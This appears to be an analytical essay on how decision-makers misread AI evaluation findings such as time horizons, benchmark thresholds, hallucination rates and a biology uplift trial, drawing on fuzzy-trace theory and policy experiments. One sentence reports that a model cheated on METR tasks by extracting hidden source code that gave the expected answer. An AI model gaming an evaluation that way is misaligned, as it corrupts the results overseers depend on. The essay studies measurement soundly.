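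Broniatowski (2021), who worked with Reyna on the formal model, reviewed the wider research on experts for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that experts are better than novices at picking out the most relevant information and ignoring the rest, and that an experienced physician can choose the right treatment after a test result while getting the underlying probabilities wrong. Interpreting a test result is more like reading an evaluation report than a framing problem is, because the physician has to decide what the information means. But the physician, unlike a minister reading a system card, is working in their own field.

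In Broniatowski's antibiotics example, a computer system estimates that a patient with a sore throat has a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial infection, and recommends against antibiotics. For most patients the gist is "antibiotics almost certainly won't help, and they could do harm". A physician who knows that this patient is unusually vulnerable to bacterial infection may take the same figure to mean "it could be bacterial" and prescribe them. The physician's knowledge of the patient determines which reading is appropriate.

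An expert can also get this wrong. If a physician prescribed antibiotics to every patient with that estimate because it's "better safe than sorry", they would write nine to nineteen unnecessary prescriptions for each one that treated a bacterial infection. Unnecessary antibiotics promote resistance, which harms other people. Broniatowski accepts that the intuition that lets experts recognise exceptions can also bias them systematically when it doesn't apply to the case.

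### Readers outside their own field

Many non-expert decision-makers have spent decades becoming experts in another field, and fuzzy-trace theory suggests two ways they could misread an evaluation report. Both are predictions, since neither has been measured on such reports.

Some non-expert readers will apply a rule literally. Reyna says that people who don't understand information fall back on its verbatim form, as patients do when they first receive a rare diagnosis. An official who doesn't know what a virology test measures can still see that a score is above the developer's threshold and conclude that the result is notable. But the official can't tell when the threshold is a poor guide, for example because the test has become too easy for any recent model.

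Others will borrow a gist from a field they know that seems similar, because adults look for meaning even when they lack the relevant knowledge. A health minister might read an uplift trial, which tests whether an AI system helps people make weapons, as if it were a drug trial. In drug regulation, "no significant effect" is a good reason to refuse approval, because the company has to show that the drug works. In an uplift trial, the same result may only mean that the trial was too small to detect a dangerous effect. A minister who takes away the gist "it doesn't work" could therefore overlook a disastrous risk.

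The theory doesn't clearly predict which of these errors a given official will make. A reasonable guess is that people import a gist when the finding resembles something familiar and follow the literal rule when it doesn't. But because the theory can explain either error afterwards, neither is strong evidence for it. To test it properly, researchers would have to use a reader's background to predict the error before the reader saw the report.

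Confidence probably won't help identify the readers who are wrong. The agents and the accountants were both more confident than the students, but neither group was less affected by wording.

### The Iraqi aluminium tubes

Broniatowski applied the theory to a real dispute over a technical finding. In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, each 900 mm long and 81 mm in outer diameter. They had to judge whether Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, or for another use, such as conventional rockets. Most of the details come from a 2004 US Senate committee report that described the dispute.

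Iraq could not legally import tubes of this class of alloy if they were more than 75 mm in diameter, because such tubes could have nuclear uses. An analyst with no engineering knowledge could correctly identify the alloy and see that the tubes' 81 mm diameter was over the limit, but then wrongly conclude that Iraq was buying nuclear material. The rule covered what could be used in a nuclear programme, which is a much wider category than what Iraq intended to use in one.

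The test results could be read the same way. The CIA spun some of the tubes until they failed, at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute. A working centrifuge would have run at about 90,000, so on a literal comparison the tubes passed.

Nuclear engineers at the Department of Energy drew the opposite conclusion from these figures. A tube that breaks only 7% to 11% above its working speed isn't strong enough to run consistently at its working speed. One expert said that briefly revving a car engine to 6,500 revolutions per minute doesn't prove that the car could cross the country at that engine speed. The engineers also knew that the tubes didn't match any known Iraqi centrifuge design, and that Iraq's earlier centrifuges had been more advanced.

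The department concluded that a centrifuge use was "credible but unlikely" and that rockets were the more likely purpose. In fuzzy-trace theory, this is an ordinal gist because it ranks two possibilities. The CIA concluded that the tubes were "probably intended" for a uranium enrichment programme, and one of its centrifuge analysts saw little other use for them. Broniatowski calls the CIA's conclusion a categorical gist and argues that this made it more persuasive. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who tried to reconcile the two views, found the CIA's presentation "very compelling". The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate then treated Iraq's pursuit of the tubes as compelling evidence of a revived enrichment effort, which became one of the main justifications for the 2003 invasion. The assessment is now widely considered wrong.

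The case fits the theory less neatly than this description implies. "Probably intended" is also a hedge, so the contrast between a flat category and a cautious ranking is partly a matter of interpretation. Readers also had unequal access to the two views. The Department of Energy's assessments had limited distribution or were narrow in scope, and the Director of Central Intelligence did not know every agency's view before September 2002. Some readers may have found the CIA's version more convincing simply because it was the one they had seen.

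The CIA's centrifuge analyst was not a novice following a rule about diameters. Broniatowski suggests that a centrifuge specialist may not know much about rockets, and a rocket specialist may not know what a centrifuge requires. If so, the CIA's reading looks more like an expert's gist applied slightly too far outside the expert's field. A Department of Energy team with expertise in both subjects eventually concluded that both uses were plausible.

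This decision shows that a correct figure and a correctly applied rule can lead to a wrong conclusion, and that the error can be hard to see without the relevant engineering knowledge. It can't test fuzzy-trace theory, because it is a single historical case with so many causes.

### Opposite lessons from the same accuracy figures

Broniatowski's NIST report includes an example closer to AI evaluation, with invented figures. A social media company is comparing four models for automatically removing malicious accounts. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that the model flags.

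| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 26.7% | 0.563 | 0.897 |
| Support vector machine | 73.2% | 1.000 | 0.716 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 52.4% | 0.834 | 0.637 |
| Logistic regression | 90.7% | 0.859 | 0.617 |

A novice who ranks the models by accuracy would put Naive Bayes (26.7%) last, well behind k-nearest-neighbour (52.4%). Broniatowski expects an expert to reverse that order. The two possible answers, malicious or not, are equally common in this example, so a coin flip would be right half the time. The expert therefore reads 52.4% as "essentially no accuracy". Naive Bayes is wrong far more often than chance would explain, so its answers must be related to the correct ones. Swapping its two labels would make it right 73.3% of the time, so the expert's gist is "some accuracy".

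The novice and the expert also disagree about the support vector machine. Precision matters most here because wrongly removing an innocent user is the worse mistake, so the novice picks the support vector machine for its perfect precision of 1.000. The expert thinks this score is "too good to be true" and suspects a fault in how the model was built. For example, a model can achieve perfect precision by flagging very few accounts. The expert instead chooses logistic regression, whose precision is good but not suspiciously perfect.

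This is a good example of what the theory calls an informed gist. The expert's categories, such as "no accuracy" and "too good to be true", are as simple as the novice's, but choosing them takes knowledge that isn't in the table, including how many possible answers there are and what a suspicious score looks like.

Broniatowski's expert doesn't notice that the table's 26.7% accuracy for Naive Bayes is inconsistent with its precision and recall. In a sample of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless accounts, a recall of 0.897 means the model flags 897 of the malicious ones. A precision of 0.563 means it also flags about 696 harmless accounts and leaves the other 304 alone. It therefore classifies 1,201 of the 2,000 accounts correctly, or about 60%. With the same precision and recall, no other mix of accounts would bring the accuracy below about 53%. Swapping the model's labels in this example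 would reduce its accuracy from 60% to 40%.

The support vector machine's recall of 0.716 also weakens the suspicion about its perfect precision. The model finds most of the malicious accounts, so it can't be reaching perfect precision by flagging only a handful, though it might still have some other fault.

The inconsistent numbers don't matter much in Broniatowski's example, which is an invented illustration, not an experiment on readers. In a real evaluation report, they would matter a great deal. The most useful gist would be "there's a mistake in this table", and a reader could reach it only by doing some arithmetic. Experts who go straight to the meaning can miss an error that a slower, more literal check would catch.

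### Numeracy and other differences between readers

Skill with numbers is separate from knowledge of a field, and it seems to help with some kinds of wording more than others. The psychologist Ellen Peters and her colleagues asked people to rate students' exam performance, describing the same result as 74% correct or 26% incorrect. People gave higher ratings when they read the percentage correct, and the difference was larger among the less numerate. A numerate reader can easily convert one figure into the other. By analogy, a numerate executive should be less affected by whether a report gives the share of harmful requests a filter blocks or the share it lets through.

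The accountants' results suggest that numeracy helps less when the choice is between a certain option and a gamble. A habit of checking one's first answer didn't reliably help either. Reyna and colleagues gave both groups the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Default-interventionist theories predict that people who do well on this test will be less affected by framing. Among the students, however, the gap between losses and gains grew from 19 percentage points for those who solved no puzzles to 44 for those who solved all three. The accountants showed no steady trend. Their top scorers had the smallest gap of any accountants, at 25 points, but it was still statistically significant.

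However, the design made it hard for reflective people to notice that the two problems had the same structure, because each participant saw the gain wording in one scenario and the loss wording in another. Broniatowski cites other studies in which people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, answered framing problems more consistently. He suggests that they notice the similarities and contradictions between problems. Readers with this trait may therefore resist a one-sided wording only if they also see the opposite wording.

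The numbers still had some influence on the accountants and students. In the first Allais choice, where the gamble has the higher expected value, 55% of accountants and 54% of students took the gamble. In the gain-framed problems, where the expected values were equal, 42% and 30% did. This fits the voting model better than the strict categorical rule, but the comparison is loose because the Allais choice was about personal winnings and the gain-framed problems were about a disease or a business.

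Numeracy can even make a judgement worse. Peters and her colleagues asked one group to rate a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise nothing. Another group rated the same bet, except that they would lose 5 cents if they didn't win. The second bet is worth about 4 cents less on average, yet people rated it as more attractive, and the difference was larger among the more numerate. Peters's explanation is that numerate people get a good or bad feeling from comparing the figures. Nine dollars looks like a lot compared with a 5-cent loss, but it is hard to judge when the alternative is winning nothing.

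If the same happens with evaluation reports, a numerate official would be especially sensitive to the figure printed beside a score. On the virology test with images, for example, Anthropic's model would look impressive next to the expert average but ordinary next to the earlier Mythos 5.

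## What the theory predicts for typical capability and risk findings

Fuzzy-trace theory can predict what a finding will mean to a reader only after someone specifies the reader's options, what the reader already knows and which values the choice will bring to mind. Suppose a report gives an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) a time horizon of 12 hours. A hospital manager who can buy the agent or buy nothing may need only "it can do real work". A manager choosing between this agent and one with a 5-hour horizon needs to know only which horizon is longer. A security official deciding whether to restrict the agent may think "it could break into our systems overnight", which brings safety to mind, whereas the managers were thinking about cost.

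Anyone who doesn't specify in advance which gist readers will take from a finding can explain almost any reading afterwards. For example, officials outside their own field might make either of two errors after reading that a trial found no significant effect of AI help on laboratory work with viruses. If an official lets the model go on sale, the theory's user can say the gist was "it doesn't help", and if the official blocks the sale, they can say it was "they had to test it on viruses".

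This is the most serious objection to applying fuzzy-trace theory to evaluation reports. It has some force even in framing experiments, where DeKay had to test three versions of the theory. It is stronger for evaluation reports because they allow many more categories than "some" and "none".

Researchers could meet the objection by collecting the gists first. One group of officials would say in their own words what a finding means and what matters in the choice. The researchers would use the most common answers to predict the decisions of a second group with the same background and options, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong. Nobody appears to have done this with AI evaluation reports. Until someone does, a prediction about any particular finding rests partly on a guess about what the reader knows and wants, but researchers can still specify a result that would count against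 it.

### A score with no reference point

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) give an "11% hallucination rate" as an example of a score with no context. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. They object that readers rarely learn from such a figure what the 11% is a share of, which users it applies to or under what conditions. The number of faulty answers depends on what the 11% is a share of. If 11% of answers contain a false claim, about one answer in nine is faulty. If 11% of individual claims are false and each answer makes ten claims, about 69% of answers contain at least one false claim, assuming the errors are independent.

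A court administrator might have to decide whether clerks may use a legal research tool with that 11% rate or should keep searching for cases by hand. If the administrator assumes that clerks never invent cases, the choice is between some invented cases and none, and the theory predicts that the administrator will prefer searching by hand. It also predicts much the same choice at a rate of 2% or 30%. Researchers could test this by showing each rate to a different group of administrators. If support for the tool fell steeply as the rate rose, the categorical prediction would be wrong.

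Even if support hardly changed, that would be only weak evidence for the theory, because Peters's explanation of the bet with the 5-cent loss predicts the same indifference to an isolated percentage. In that explanation, people need a comparison before a figure feels good or bad. Schwartz and Waters argue that decision-makers need simple gists about value and risk, drawing on research into how experts communicate with lay people, but they did not measure how anyone read the 11%. They are also proposing their own evaluation programme to fill the gap.

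An index value is harder to interpret. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which in November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record. Every leading model has some capability, so "some" and "none" can't separate them. A reader who sees both the score and the lead should therefore settle on the order, "this is the best model". If readers see only 174, they have to find a meaning elsewhere, perhaps in the IQ scale, where 174 would be extraordinary, though nobody seems to have tested whether readers make that connection. If most readers declined to judge the number, that would count against the theory's claim that adults look for meaning even when they lack the relevant knowledge. Epoch's own data offer a better comparison, because the record had been rising by about 14 points a year, which makes five points roughly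 four months of progress.

Even a correct ranking of models can mislead a manager making a staffing decision. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A manager could fairly take the gist "it's the best model" from the index, but not "it can do an analyst's job."

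### Time horizons

A time horizon does have a reference point, human working time, which everyone understands. That may be part of the reason people misread it.

Researchers at METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated that leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task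 length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI pointed out that for the best model in the original results, the horizon fell from about an hour at 50% success to about 15 minutes at 80%. That corresponds to a *k* of 1. Such a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. To reach 99%, the tasks would have to take a human only about 36 seconds, although METR's data are too thin to support an estimate at that level.

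This calculation doesn't measure how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. The 50% also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of succeeding on each task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

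An executive deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised for an afternoon might read that its time horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes. The theory predicts that the executive will take this to mean "it can work alone for about five hours". Because people store wording and meaning separately, an executive who correctly recalls the "50%" in the definition a week later should be almost as likely to leave the agent alone as one who has forgotten it. If executives who remembered the definition supervised the agent much more closely than those who forgot it, that would be evidence against the theory.

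Nobody has run that experiment, but the misreading is well documented. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon measure published a list of corrections to what people had concluded from it. The first correction is that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently. Epoch AI had earlier warned against a different misreading, seen on Twitter, that AIs can do most tasks that humans can do in an hour. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the doubling of the horizon as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months.

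A rising time horizon supports the ordinal gist "longer than before", but not "twice as good". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

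The 4 hours 49 minutes in the executive's report is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If the executive wants to hand over a four-hour afternoon of work, the model would fail at most tasks of that length at the low end of the interval and succeed at most of them at the high end. An executive who remembers only "about five hours" loses the fact that the measurement doesn't settle which is true.

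Later estimates were even less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and did not take the number literally. At the start of 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs where the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

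In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of the latter, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the time horizon, compared with seven in the original paper.

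In this case the gist may be more reliable than the number. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much more sensitive, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. "AI is quickly getting better at software tasks" would therefore still be true with errors that would make "4 hours 49 minutes" badly wrong.

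Witkin's *Against the METR graph* disputes even the trend. He notes that METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired professionals on problems from METR's codebase. If that gap is larger for long tasks than for short ones, the doubling time is wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would be one bias of this kind. The trend still seems much better established than any one horizon.

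A buyer who takes a horizon as a promise about office work could be very disappointed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived his projections from scores on Epoch's index, and METR did not measure them, so the exact ratios deserve some caution.

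The misreadings of the time horizon fit fuzzy-trace theory, but other explanations fit at least as well. Witkin quotes METR's own summary, which proposed measuring AI performance by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". A reader who takes those words literally will believe something close to the misreading without relying on gist. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, blamed the complexity of the measures. If that is the cause, a clearer definition would solve the problem. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts instead that many readers would recite the clearer definition and still make the same decision.

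### Threshold verdicts

An evaluator who applies a capability threshold turns a continuous, uncertain measurement into a yes or no before the reader sees it. This can remove the uncertainty, as when "may cross" in Anthropic's detailed CB-1 findings on Mythos 5.1 became "has" in the executive summary.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests three models on the same 200 questions and requires stronger safeguards at a score of 80%.

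| Model | Correct answers | Score | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 158 | 79% | 73% to 85% | Below |
| B | 162 | 81% | 76% to 86% | Above |
| C | 110 | 55% | 48% to 62% | Below |

A and C get the same verdict and B gets a different one, although A's score differs from B's by only four questions and from C's by 48. If the test is the only evidence about the models, there is about a 36% chance that A's underlying score is above the line, the same chance that B's is below it, and a 31% chance that A is more capable than B.

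An official who demands safeguards for B and none for A may be following a rule that requires it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify the risk of AI models. An official who applies such a legal category is doing the job properly. To test the theory, researchers would therefore have to ask readers how dangerous each model is, separately from what the rule requires. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that readers without statistical training will judge A to be more like C than like B, even with the scores in view. If they judge A to be more like B, they are using the numbers.

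Moving the line would be an even better test. Suppose other readers see the same scores with the line at 75%, so that A and B are both above it. The theory predicts that the difference in danger they see between A and B would mostly disappear. The researchers would need to tell readers that the line is arbitrary, because readers could otherwise reasonably assume that the experts put it where danger begins.

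Readers may also form categories that the evaluator didn't supply. A reader who knows about sampling error could group A and B as "too close to call", which is as simple as "below" and much better informed. Another might take A's 79% to mean "almost over the line". The theory is consistent with all of these categories, so researchers would have to predict from a reader's training which one the reader will form. No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI threshold verdicts.

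### A null result in an uplift trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks, three of which made up the core of the process for producing a virus. The virus in the trial was harmless.

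| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05. On the main outcome, the group with AI did slightly worse, and the trial found no significant effect.

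Suppose a minister with no training in statistics is deciding whether developers must add biology safeguards, and reads that the trial found "no significant difference". The theory predicts that the minister will take the gist to be "AI doesn't help", which could easily become "no risk". But the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The trial is compatible with AI seriously hindering beginners and with AI more than doubling their chance of success.

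The interval is so wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and in a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results lean towards some benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. None of this is conclusive. The researchers devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The significant result for growing cells excludes people who attended too rarely, so it no longer compares the full randomly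 assigned groups, and it is one of several comparisons. A fair gist would be "probably some help, but nobody knows how much".

Even that gist applies only to the models of mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

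A pair of invented trials could test the prediction about the minister. Both would report "no significant difference", but one would have Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.24 to 2.62 and the other an interval of 0.95 to 1.05. A statistician should see that the first result is inconclusive and the second is good evidence that AI makes almost no difference. The theory predicts that readers without statistical training would relax the safeguards equally often after either trial, even with the intervals in front of them. If they also treated the trials very differently, that would refute at least the version of the theory that predicts a purely categorical reading.

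The researchers would also have to control which sentence the reader takes the gist from. Hong and colleagues' abstract reports no significant difference in completing the workflow, but also that the models "were associated with a modest performance benefit". A minister who remembers the second statement could conclude "it helps people make viruses". Fuzzy-trace theory doesn't predict which gist a reader will take away. Nobody has yet measured how officials read this trial, so the example shows a possible misreading but isn't evidence that readers make it.

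### "Cannot be ruled out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Hong and colleagues' trial also tested Opus 4, among other models. An official could therefore have read that Opus 4's danger "cannot be ruled out" and later that the models in the trial, including Opus 4, made "no significant difference". The two statements are compatible because a trial with such a wide interval rules out very little, even though the first sounds like a warning and the second like an all-clear.

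The trial's main result can be stated accurately in either form, as "the trial found no significant improvement with AI" or as "the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubles a beginner's chance of success". If researchers gave each sentence to a different group of officials, fuzzy-trace theory would predict more demands for safeguards from the group that read the second. Equal demands would count against the theory, but a difference would support it only weakly, because the explicated valence account also predicts that people will respond unfavorably to a negative description. The officials might also reasonably infer that a writer who mentions a doubling has some cause to worry about one.

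"Cannot be ruled out" is the hardest of these findings for the theory because it has two natural gists with opposite consequences. One is "there's some risk", and the other is "effectively none", which might occur to a reader who has noticed that scientists almost never rule anything out. If researchers choose the gist after seeing the decision, any decision will fit the theory.

How readers interpret a finding that a dangerous capability has not been ruled out should depend on the options they are comparing. Suppose a health department is choosing between two AI systems, and evaluators have ruled out the capability in only one. The finding is then the only categorical difference between the systems, so the theory predicts that the department will read it as "some risk" and choose the other system. If the capability has not been ruled out in either system, the theory predicts that the department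 will decide on something else, such as price. This second prediction is not distinctive to fuzzy-trace theory, because any sensible buyer ignores a drawback that both products share equally.

Stating a probability would make the prediction more distinctive. Some departments could read that the evaluators can't rule out the capability but put its probability below 1 in 10,000, and others that they put it below 1 in 10. If the alternative is a system for which the capability has been ruled out, the strict categorical rule predicts that both groups will avoid the first system about equally often. The voting model predicts less aversion at 1 in 10,000 if the first system is also cheaper or better, because the exact quantities then favour it. A large difference between the groups would be strong evidence against the strict rule but only weak evidence against the voting model.

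### Generalising from people to AI

Readers may also misjudge AI because they reason about it as they would about a person. If a job applicant can do five hours of difficult programming, an employer can assume that the applicant can use a web browser and make coffee. That assumption fails for AI. The METR researcher reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

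For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. People's judgements were consistent enough to predict with language-processing software, but the models often didn't perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with questions the models got wrong.

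In laboratory experiments by the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, participants expected tasks to be as hard for AI as they are for people, so they concluded too much from its failures on tasks that people find easy and from its successes on tasks that people find hard. Footnotes to Epoch AI's essay also describe an online challenge to predict which tasks GPT-4 could do, in which the median participant seems to have done worse than someone who gave every task a 50% chance.

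Readers may draw the same inference from benchmark scores. GPQA is a test of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. Salaudeen and colleagues found that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, but not the much broader claim, made by some developers, that it can reason at a graduate level. A human student who could answer the questions could usually also reason at that level. Salaudeen and colleagues did not study readers, but they wrote their policy brief because they believe such claims already mislead policymakers.

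For capability scores, this account is more specific than fuzzy-trace theory. It predicts what the reader will conclude, for instance that a model with a high physics score can also do a physicist's other work. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the reader will form a simple conclusion and base a decision on it, but doesn't specify what the conclusion will be. The two are compatible, and human-like generalisation could be the background knowledge from which readers form their gists. The human-like generalisation account explains much less about threshold verdicts or "cannot be ruled out", which readers can misread without comparing the AI to a person.

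Two experiments could still separate fuzzy-trace theory from human-like generalisation. One would keep the score at 82% and change only the task, from graduate physics to reading a clock. Human-like generalisation predicts that the physics score will raise expectations of the AI's other abilities much more than the clock-reading score will. The other would keep the task and change only the precision, from "82.4%" to "82%" to "most questions". Fuzzy-trace theory predicts almost no change in the decision, and the work on generalisation makes no prediction. The documented misreadings of time horizons can't separate the two explanations, because nobody recorded what those readers had seen, what they remembered or what they were trying to decide.

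## How officials and managers use numerical evidence in experiments

Researchers have barely studied how officials read AI evaluation reports, but they have given officials other numerical evidence in experiments, such as results from social programmes and estimates of a military mission's chance of success. The participants include senior civil servants, mayors, members of parliament and military officers. They resemble the readers of evaluation reports much more closely than do the students and online panel members who provided most of the evidence for fuzzy-trace theory.

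### What a larger effect is worth

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested whether US federal officials value a programme more when it does more good. The 191 participants came from 22 agencies and worked with evidence in their jobs, and most held senior posts. Each official read about six hypothetical programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. For each, they chose the highest cost at which it would be worth funding, with options ranging from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

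The descriptions gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted and what kind of outcome the programme changed. If a programme changed only an intermediate outcome, such as clicks on an advert for a health group, the description also stated how many clicks led to people joining. Toma and Bell varied these facts at random and combined them to measure impact in person-years of benefit. In their example, a programme reaches 1 million people and raises an intermediate outcome by 10 percentage points for one year, and 1 in 100 of the people affected goes on to the final outcome. Its impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1, or 1,000 person-years. The best version of each programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

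The study's main result is that officials' valuations of a program rose by an average of 0.33% for each 1% increase in its impact, an elasticity of 0.33. The elasticity would be 1 if valuations rose in proportion to impact. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, the US government's summary of the study from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45.

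The ratio of two valuations equals the ratio of the two impacts raised to the power 0.33. Suppose an official would pay up to $1 million for a programme that delivers 1,000 person-years of benefit. The same official would pay about $10 million for a programme that delivers 1 million person-years, because 1,000^0.33 is about 10. That is $1,000 per person-year for the small programme but only $10 for the large one. Doubling the impact adds about 26% to the valuation. Toma and Bell describe this as 33%, but an elasticity converts directly into percentages only when the changes are small.

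The researchers also tested two decision aids. One showed officials the best version of a programme next to a weaker version. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each listed price into an annual cost per person helped. A representative sample of 500 US citizens did a similar experiment, in which some assessments came with both aids.

| Participants and format | Elasticity | Increase in value for 1,000 times the impact |
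|---|---|---|
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | about 4 times |
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | about 10 times |
| Officials, impact calculator | 0.53 | about 40 times |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | about 60 times |
| Public, both aids | 0.60 | about 65 times |
| Fully proportional | 1 | 1,000 times |

The difference between officials and the public could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so the experiment is only weak evidence that working with evidence makes people more responsive to it. The aids had a much clearer effect. Together they raised the officials' elasticity by an average of 0.20, mainly because officials with an aid put a lower value on the weak programmes. But officials who had used an aid were no more responsive when they later assessed a programme without one.

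### Gist or difficult arithmetic

Fuzzy-trace theory suggests an obvious explanation for the low elasticity. An official who takes away "this programme helps a lot of people" has no reason to pay 1,000 times as much when it helps 1,000 times as many. Toma and Bell favour a different explanation, that officials find it hard to turn facts about impact into a dollar value. In their model, an official starts from a prior idea of what such a programme is worth and moves only part of the way towards the evidence:

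perceived impact = λ × stated impact + (1 − λ) × prior

Here λ is the official's sensitivity to the evidence. It is below 1 when the problem is difficult, and simplifying the problem should raise it.

The paper's best evidence on why valuations respond weakly to impact comes from the impact calculator, which made officials' valuations much more responsive even though it only did the arithmetic for them and gave them no new information. Officials who felt more certain of their answers were also more responsive, as were members of the public who scored higher on numeracy. Time spent on the questions made no detectable difference, so inattention is an unlikely cause of the weak response. In a follow-up with 250 members of the public, the typical participant said that valuations should rise tenfold when impact does, so people don't seem to think that a weak response is right.

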